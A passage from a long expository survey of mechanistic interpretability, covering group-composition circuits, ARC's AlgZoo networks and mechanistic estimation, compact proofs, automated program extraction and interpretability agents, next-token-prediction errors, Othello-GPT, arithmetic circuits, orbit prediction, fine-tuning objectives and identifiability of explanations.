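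The missing structure is easiest to picture with four cards. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its four corners in the same way. The matrices describe these rotations and reflections. The shuffles that move a particular corner to a particular position form a coset. A unit whose weights follow the movements of a corner therefore shows both patterns. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's response to one of its inputs has both patterns only if the response has this form. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

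In their account, each unit belongs to a pair of corners. If the right answer moves the second corner to the first, the unit's two inputs cancel and it stays at 0. When active, the unit lowers the score of the answers that would make that move. A complete circuit for five cards has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The less common one needs ten points instead of five, and so at least 100 units instead of 25.

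Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and got results in the same direction. They therefore chose a stricter test, mathematical proof. They reasoned that a good explanation should make it possible to prove a network accurate with less work than trying every input. Their program used the explanation to build an idealized network, then calculated how far the real network could differ from it without giving a wrong answer.

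Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Trying all 14,400 inputs took an average of 2.2 seconds, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, so a failed proof is weak evidence against the explanation.

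They examined the failures and found that many of those networks really did depart from their account. Some, for instance, were missing pairs of corners. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. But all of the networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so someone who stopped after finding either pattern could easily have claimed to understand them all.

### Why training produces waves

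Describing the finished network does not explain why gradient descent produces waves, which the task does not specify. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others. The starting weights therefore effectively determine the single frequency that the unit ends up with.

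A single unit of this kind gives a noisy answer. In experiments by He and colleagues with *p* = 23 and 512 hidden units, the units covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the starting points of their waves were spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds the units' outputs together, the errors largely cancel and the right answer has the highest score, which the researchers compare to a majority vote.

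He, Wang and colleagues extended their earlier analysis in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). They proved that for any finite group and almost any random initialization, each hidden unit settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image where the two differ. This makes it much less surprising that Chughtai and colleagues kept finding representations, and that which ones they found varied with the seed.

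Both proofs assume very gradual training and units that square their input instead of setting negative values to zero. They also assume that the network trains on the complete table of answers. The network could therefore succeed by memorizing, but it still learns waves, so the pressure to generalize cannot be the whole reason it learns them. That pressure does matter for grokking, which He and colleagues treat separately as one stage of memorization followed by two of generalization.

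The task itself doesn't require smooth waves either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer gets wider. The training procedure can matter as well as the starting weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on addition modulo 31, using the same data and starting weights for each comparison, and reports that even the way weight decay enters the calculation makes a difference.

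### What the analysts knew beforehand

The researchers who explained these networks drew on mathematics they already knew, whereas the networks began with no information about circles, matrices or cosets. Nanda and colleagues could recognize the rotation algorithm because one of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the activations were periodic, and because Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities were already standard mathematics. Chughtai and colleagues trace their project to a conversation at a party, where Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw the connection with representation theory. Marks then supplied the core of the algorithm, and the researchers looked for it in the weights. McCracken and colleagues expected to find the Chinese remainder theorem, and devised approximate cosets when the networks did not follow it exactly.

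Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had: they could test every possible input, the network was small, and mathematicians had long studied the task. They could search the subgroups only because someone had already cataloged them. Even so, they found the work difficult and the result surprising.

Explanatory inversion partly worked here. Nobody appears to have described the pizza algorithm before a network learned it, and Zhong and colleagues found it because the network's scores did not fit the algorithm they expected. But they could describe it briefly with school geometry, using midpoints and lines. For a task without such a mathematical theory, like recognizing cats, an analyst would have to notice that an unfamiliar pattern was a method.

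## How complete an explanation of a very small network can be

The accounts of modular addition and shuffling mostly concerned how networks reach right answers. A complete explanation would also cover their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026, a collection of trained networks that shows how hard such an explanation is to find. The networks perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

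### Finding the second-largest number

In the family of networks that ARC studied longest, the task is to report which position in a list holds the second-largest number. The numbers come from a bell curve centered on zero, so about half of them are negative.

Each network reads the list one number at a time. At every step, each hidden unit adds a multiple of the new number to multiples of all the hidden units' previous activations, and replaces a negative sum with 0. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position from the hidden activations, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

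The smallest network in ARC's case study has two hidden units and 10 weights, and it reads two numbers. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. From their analysis of this network, the researchers built a version by hand that is always right. Call its hidden units A and B:

- A takes the new number, subtracts its own previous activation and adds B's.
- B takes minus the new number, adds A's previous activation and subtracts its own.
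- The score for the first position is A − B, and the score for the second is B − A.

For the list 3, 5, A is 3 after the first number and B is 0, because its sum is negative. After the second number, A is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and B's sum is −5 + 3 − 0 = −2, so B is 0 again. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly chooses the first. In general, A ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B as the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

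The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights but subtracts less exactly. It compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second, and the two multipliers depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the multipliers can differ without changing the answer. For example, if both numbers are positive and the second is larger, it still comes out larger when given more weight. In the other two regions the multipliers have to match, and they do to about 1 part in 2,048.

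The network therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are nearly equal and lie in one of those two regions. The researchers calculated that this happens 1 time in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate they measured.

### An explanation as an estimate

That calculation is a *mechanistic estimate*, an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, and judges the estimate in two ways.

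One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 takes tens of thousands of samples, while the calculation above took a few operations. Not every mechanistic estimate is this good. If a network chooses among ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights.

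The stricter way, *surprise accounting*, counts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single coin toss. Each check in an explanation costs bits if it could easily have come out differently. For the 10-weight network, the researchers counted:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which multiplier was larger in each of the four harmless regions;
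- about 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two, at 11 bits each.

An explanation is complete if the total, here about 40 bits, is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to push the multipliers close together. The standard prevents a long list of checks from counting as understanding. In a deeper network the number of regions grows exponentially, and checking them all would take more bits than the weights contain.

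This standard is odd in some ways, because a programmer can understand how a chess program chooses its moves without being able to calculate how often it will win. But it rules out vague accounts such as "the network keeps track of the largest number so far," which can't be used to predict whether the network will be right 95% of the time or 60%.

### From 32 weights to 432

The 32-weight network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region was no longer good enough, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, though they are less sure that they fully understand the network. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

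The next network they studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and gets 95.3% right. After rescaling, they found two units, numbers 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the other units. Unit 2 adds up the previous activations of both. Unit 4 takes the new number and subtracts that same total. For a list that starts 3, 7, 5, they behave like this:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 |
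|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If every number so far is negative, both are 0. Three more units build on these two. Units 1 and 6 each track the largest number with one recent position left out. This is useful for the task because leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum of the list from 7 to 5, which shows both that 7 was the largest and that the runner-up is 5. Leaving out either of the other numbers doesn't change the maximum.

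The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these left-out maximums and is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units and the trained network has 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of its units to those of the hand-built network. They also had no way to track the errors in their approximations, which grow as the units become more complex, and they never obtained a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

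Explanatory inversion half succeeded. By studying the trained network, the researchers found a method that does the task better than the network does, but they still could not explain the network. They cannot use the hand-built network to explain why the trained one gets nearly one list in twenty wrong.

The Alignment Research Center posed an open challenge to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, the method must also work on average over versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

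Two readers made progress in the comments on the announcement. One found a simple formula that described four of the hidden units very closely, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. This reader had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's *position*, which is what it has to report.

The other, Keane, sorted most of the units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons". When Keane set all but the two largest numbers to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes seem to come from interference from the other eight. Keane also noticed that the rest of the calculation is linear, and much easier to analyze, once one knows which units are active at each step. Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing which units are active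 from the weights instead of observing them in test runs. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a solution to the challenge.

### Proofs that assume the worst

An older standard is even stricter about the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, scored explanations by how short a proof of the network's accuracy they allow and how much accuracy that proof guarantees. The later study of networks that combine shuffles used the same idea.

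Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each had one attention head, which gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and copied what it attended to. In the list 9, 10, 12, 11, the 12 therefore gets about 71% of the attention.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so one valid proof is to try them all, which requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head averages whatever it attends to. If the network answers correctly on certain simpler lists, such as 9, 9, 12, 11 and 10, 10, 12, 11, it must also answer correctly on the list that mixes them. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Any part of the network that the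 explanation doesn't cover must be assumed to take whatever values would do the most damage, which amounts to a harsher form of ablation.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Across 102 types of proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The guarantees were also better when the explanation was more faithful. Among proofs that treated attention as depending only on a number's size, guarantees were better for networks that fit this pattern more closely. This is a good sign that the score measures something real about an explanation.

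It also measures the skill of whoever writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one refinement in how the proof combines two worst cases, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the explanation of the network was the same. (The shuffle proofs had a similar weakness.)

The main difficulty was that small errors compound. If four numbers might each be up to 10% too high, their product could be up to 46% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), though in practice some errors would probably cancel out. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of four weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. They suggest, as one remedy, giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning about what typically happens, as ARC's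 mechanistic estimates do.

### Estimates for random networks

These estimates now work well for networks with random weights. Suppose a hidden unit adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The sum follows the same curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the unit replaces negative sums with 0, we can calculate without running the network that its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

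The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer independent and don't follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by passing a summary from layer to layer. The summary includes each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together and, if necessary, more complicated relations. With 256 units per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

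The methods did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed to draw about 5,700 samples, one method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would almost never include such an event.

None of this yet solves the 432-weight network. The method's guarantees assume random weights, and training makes the weights non-random in ways that affect the result. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls random networks the "base case" and trained ones the "inductive step", as in a proof by induction. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to detect structure as training adds it to the weights and pass it on to the estimator. In June 2026 ARC announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it is also about random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest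 with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Recovering programs automatically

If explaining 432 weights takes experts this much effort, an obvious response is to automate the work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, in *Opening the AI black box*, did so in 2024 with a system called MIPS, which turns small trained networks into Python programs:

1. Search for the simplest network that performs the task perfectly.
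2. Simplify its weights.
3. Group its hidden activations into a limited number of states, and record which state follows which.
4. Find a short formula that fits those records.

A suitable network for reporting whether a string contains an odd number of 1s would have two groups of activations, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count. Reading a 1 moves the activation from one group to the other, and reading a 0 leaves it in the same group. MIPS would look for a formula that describes these moves.

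MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing programs from descriptions of the tasks, without examining any network. Between them, they solved 43 different tasks.

MIPS is a fairly pure form of explanatory inversion, since it learns the algorithm from the network and uses no human-written code. But it would probably not help with ARC's challenge. The 432-weight network takes continuous inputs, so its activations need not fall into separate groups. MIPS also starts from a network that makes no mistakes, whereas the challenge is largely to account for them.

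*Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from transformers with a special discrete design. When the task was to add the last two numbers in a sequence, it recovered a short program from all three one-layer networks of each design that had an attention head, but from no one-layer network without a head. Here too, the designers chose a type of network they expected to be readable.

AI agents can now do some of the analyst's work on ordinary networks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already analyzed. The agent proposed hypotheses about what each component did, and designed and ran experiments to test them. Its descriptions matched the published ones fairly well.

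Three problems weaken that result. The same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of experimental results and had to answer at once. It also seemed to have memorized at least one of the published analyses. The published descriptions were also not always right. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 other texts it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

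*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using 84 circuits in networks that researchers trained to follow known programs, so the agents' explanations can be compared with a correct answer. In both tests, agents describe each component in words. An agent could do this very well and still be unable to estimate how often a network is wrong. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that the bottleneck is now checking the agents' findings rather than running the experiments.

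### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

ARC released its networks during a debate about what interpretability should try to achieve. The *ambitious* aim is to explain networks completely or almost completely. The *pragmatic* aim is to understand enough to solve a particular problem, such as detecting deception, and to judge methods by whether they help. Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular-addition networks, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for the pragmatic aim in late 2025.

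Language models have billions of weights rather than 32, which is a good reason to be pragmatic about how complete an explanation should be. Another reason is that partial explanations can be useful. For example, the account of the bracket-closing circuit correctly predicted one kind of error, although it wasn't enough to calculate the model's overall accuracy. Finding the smallest circuit for a behavior can also be computationally intractable.

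The Alignment Research Center thinks researchers seeking ambitious explanations of neural networks have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It considers understanding AlgZoo's small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, because large language models can easily do the same tasks.

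A small network may be unusually hard to read for its size, which weakens this argument. The 432-weight network has only 16 hidden units to do what the hand-built one does with 22, and a network with more units might use separate ones for separate jobs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that in an improved version of an early image-recognition network, 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, while almost none were in the original. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. But understanding units one at a time is not enough for ARC's purposes, as the five readable units in the 432-weight network showed.

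The better argument for seeking a more complete explanation is that one covering 99% of what a model does may leave out the rare failure someone is worried about, and sampling may never reveal it. Winer wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without needing an example of it, and then train the model to reduce that probability. Winer also argues that deception would arise from how a model's parts interact, so checking each part separately would not find it.

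Pursuing this goal may not produce explanations people can read. ARC is looking for an algorithm that produces estimates at scale, and says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Such an algorithm might correctly calculate a network's error rate without providing a higher-level account of how the network works.

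## Language models trained only to predict the next token

For most of its training, a large language model's only task is to predict the next piece of text. This is a much thinner description than the Alignment Research Center had for its 432-weight network, since the Center could state exactly what that network was supposed to do. The language model is also millions of times larger.

These pieces are *tokens*, which Griffiths and colleagues describe as words, parts of words or symbols. Common words usually take fewer tokens than rare ones, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss is

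−log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". After "I wrote a", a good model gives a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". If the next word is "book" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, that word adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 would have added only 0.7.

The training objective doesn't mention grammar, arithmetic or facts. But text on the Internet contains strings like "17 + 34 = 51", so a model that can add will predict some of it better than a model that can't. Most of the specification is therefore in text that nobody has read in full. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

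### Predicting errors from the objective

Ku and colleagues argue that the training objective is a good place to start because people wrote it down, whereas the model's behavior and weights are much harder to understand. This is Marr's order of analysis, applied to a network that already exists. In the best-known attempt, *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would make certain errors even on tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.)

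Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding it requires no judgment about which sentences are likely. A model trained on text, however, looks for the most probable answer given the message, and by Bayes' rule

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer).

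The last factor is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If the model estimated P(message | answer) perfectly, the last factor would not affect its output, because P(message | answer) would be zero for every wrong answer. Trained models only approximate P(message | answer), so the last factor can change which answer they output.

One of the coded messages read "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letters favor "chanted" by 0.9 to 0.1, but that "changed" is 100 times more likely in such a sentence. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for "changed", so "changed" is about 11 times more probable overall. On messages built this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary sentence more often than the right one.

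For a more systematic test, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at the two extremes. The article-swapping figures come from the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), and the counting figures from Ku and colleagues.

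| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Count letters (30 is a more common number than 29) | 97% | 17% |

By the same reasoning, models should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, because fewer examples make for worse estimates. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are fairly common. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these three shifts and under 3% with any of the other 22. A system that moved each letter back by the required number of places would handle any shift, but someone who tested only the common ones could have mistaken GPT-4 for such a system. When GPT-4 failed, it often produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be" for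 a message about a doctor of humanities.

These are impressive predictions to make without looking inside the network, but they are only comparative. The argument gives reason to expect lower accuracy on improbable answers, but not to expect a figure of 13%. It also reveals little about the network's method, since McCoy and colleagues expect similar effects in any system that models text. Claude 3, for example, did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had a more general way of decoding, although its accuracy was still unusually high for a shift of 13.

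### Newer models and the same errors

Some of the same researchers later tested o1, an OpenAI model with additional training in step-by-step reasoning (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). o1 was much better at rare tasks than those older models. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it generated more reasoning text when the answer was improbable. Even where it made almost no errors, as with acronyms, it wrote far more before answering the rare version.

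Models have become much better at counting letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either case. Altered riddles remain harder. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered 84.9% of genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of altered ones. The paper links this gap to frequent patterns in training text. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 91% of all the riddles correctly.

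In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured such a preference more directly. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced each one. No shift is more likely than any other for a random string, yet every model favored some shifts. One strongly preferred a single small shift, possibly because Julius Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3. The preferences differed from model to model, so the task of predicting the next token does not fully determine them.

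### The board inside an Othello network

Deriving a network's behavior from its objective doesn't reveal the intermediate computations that produce its answer. The best-known attempt to find them in a next-token predictor uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current position, which can change a lot with each move.

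*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, with no boards or rules in its training data. The network has 25 million weights, and over 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). In the 2022 paper, nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, but linear probes, which just add up weighted activations, did poorly.

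*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The earlier probes were trained to detect black and white discs, but the network represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Working out its color from the label and the turn is the two-switch task again, which no weighted sum can do. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" worked well. The network's representation also suits the task better, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

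Interventions gave stronger evidence. When researchers changed the activations so that a disc in effect belonged to the other player, the predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the representation affects the output. The result also holds for other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even with a single layer, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board in seven language models, with accuracies of up to 99%.

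In the resulting account, the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. This is a success for explanatory inversion, because training produced the board and the analysts' first guess about its form was wrong. Still, they knew to look for a board. The second step may also be more complicated, because *Emergent Linear Representations* found hints that the network uses several circuits to choose legal moves late in the game.

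### Three accounts of addition

For arithmetic in ordinary language models, researchers have proposed three different accounts.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics". Many hidden units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180 or a number with a particular last digit, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single unit identifies the answer, but the correct answer gets the highest total score.

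In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that language models use trigonometry to add. They found that three models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then add using a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition.

Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is correct. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

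These accounts overlap. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 is a heuristic, follows a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, and could belong to the exact path in Claude. Similarly, a unit that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could help with a rough estimate. Nikankin and colleagues described individual units, Kantamneni and Tegmark described how models represent numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues described how information flows from the question to the answer. None of the accounts includes an explicit carry, which is consistent with Sutter and colleagues not finding a carry variable in Llama 3.1 using rotations alone.

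The accounts disagree about how the models combine the two numbers. A rotation handles every pair of digits in the same way, whereas a table of last digits needs separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 9, so damage to part of the table could spoil one sum and leave the other intact. Differences between the models explain only some of this disagreement, because the heuristics and trigonometry studies both examined GPT-J and a Pythia model. Claude 3.5 Haiku may use a different method, but the disagreement could also come from the different tools Anthropic used to study it.

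### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In Othello, the network learned the variable that the analysts expected. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a similar result in astronomy by testing whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of force. Kepler's description of the planets' orbits as ellipses is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems.

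A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position of planets moving around a sun. Its training data consisted of 10 million simulated sequences, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 intervals so that positions could serve as tokens. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems outside the training data.

The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces and tested the network on the rest, which it predicted poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula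 for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

That comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. The mass does affect how much the sun wobbles, but Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times the Earth-sun distance, and each interval was about 0.014 times that distance wide. The network therefore had little chance of learning the masses it needed to calculate forces, while the comparison model was given them. Predicting acceleration, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass, would have been a better test.

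This objection doesn't explain the result for our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the network could have learned it from the sample forces. The strange formulas are weaker evidence. If predictions are bad enough, a program that searches for formulas will find a different odd one in each sample. These formulas show that the predictions follow no simple law, but not that the network contains five laws of gravity.

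One could also object that further training tests how easily a network can reuse what it has learned, not whether it has learned it. Vafa and colleagues would largely accept this description, since they set out to measure inductive bias. They trained networks on many small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, such as the position on an Othello board. A network that generalizes from the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one with no earlier training scored 0.71.

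This result is compatible with the work on Othello-GPT, though the two seem to conflict, because a network can use a representation of the board to choose moves and still not rely on it when learning something else. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks treated different boards more alike when those boards allowed the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which was all the original task required.

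Freeborn (2026) suggests in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that this is common. Under Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis", networks learn real regularities, but often as many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles. The orbit network fits this description, though other design choices might have produced a different result. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture. In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a transformer could learn Newtonian forces with much less help. They used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and let the network see only the most recent positions.

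### What later training adds

Few people use a language model that has only learned to predict Internet text. Developers usually train it further, and each stage adds to the specification:

- In *instruction tuning*, the model learns from examples of good responses. The loss can be the same formula as before, applied to text that people have chosen for this purpose.
- In training on preferences, people or other models compare responses, and the model learns to produce the kind that they prefer.
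- In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right.

*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the shift from reducing prediction errors to maximizing reward as a likely reason for o1's improvement. The new objective is closer to what users want, but it is still a thin specification. A reward for the right answer to 36 + 59 doesn't specify whether the model should carry the 1 or use two parallel paths.

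The original objective can also continue to matter. Many developers penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. In the standard version, the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25, so that the reward multiplies the probability of a right answer by e⁴, or about 55. A right answer that started at 10% rises to about 86%. One that started at 0.1% rises only to about 5%. A weaker penalty would raise both, and some developers use none, but then the model still has to produce the right answer occasionally before the reward can reinforce it.

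This may be part of the reason o1 still did worse on improbable answers. McCoy and colleagues also suggest that probability could affect the model as it writes each step or as it chooses between lines of reasoning. They conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimization applied to a system. They could not do this for o1 because OpenAI had not published the details of its training.

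## When several explanations fit the same network

The three accounts of how language models add show that analysts can describe the same kind of network differently and all have good evidence. Sometimes several explanations of a single network pass every test its analysts have chosen. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would rule out all but one value.

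Suppose a café prints only the total on its receipts. If every customer buys one coffee and one muffin and pays $7, the coffee might cost $4 and the muffin $3, or the coffee $5 and the muffin $2. More receipts for the same order won't show which prices are right. An $11 receipt for two coffees and a muffin will, because the second coffee must have cost the extra $4.

For a neural network, *identifiability* means that the evidence and the chosen criteria single out one explanation. Several explanations can fit the same trained network, even if the analyst knows every weight. This is a separate problem from networks learning different methods when trained from different random seeds.

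### Listing every explanation of a small network

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into yes-or-no answers, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They searched in two orders:

- In "where-then-what", the analyst first finds a circuit that gives the network's answers by itself, then works out what the circuit computes.
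- In "what-then-where", the order used in tests of causal abstraction, the analyst states an algorithm first.

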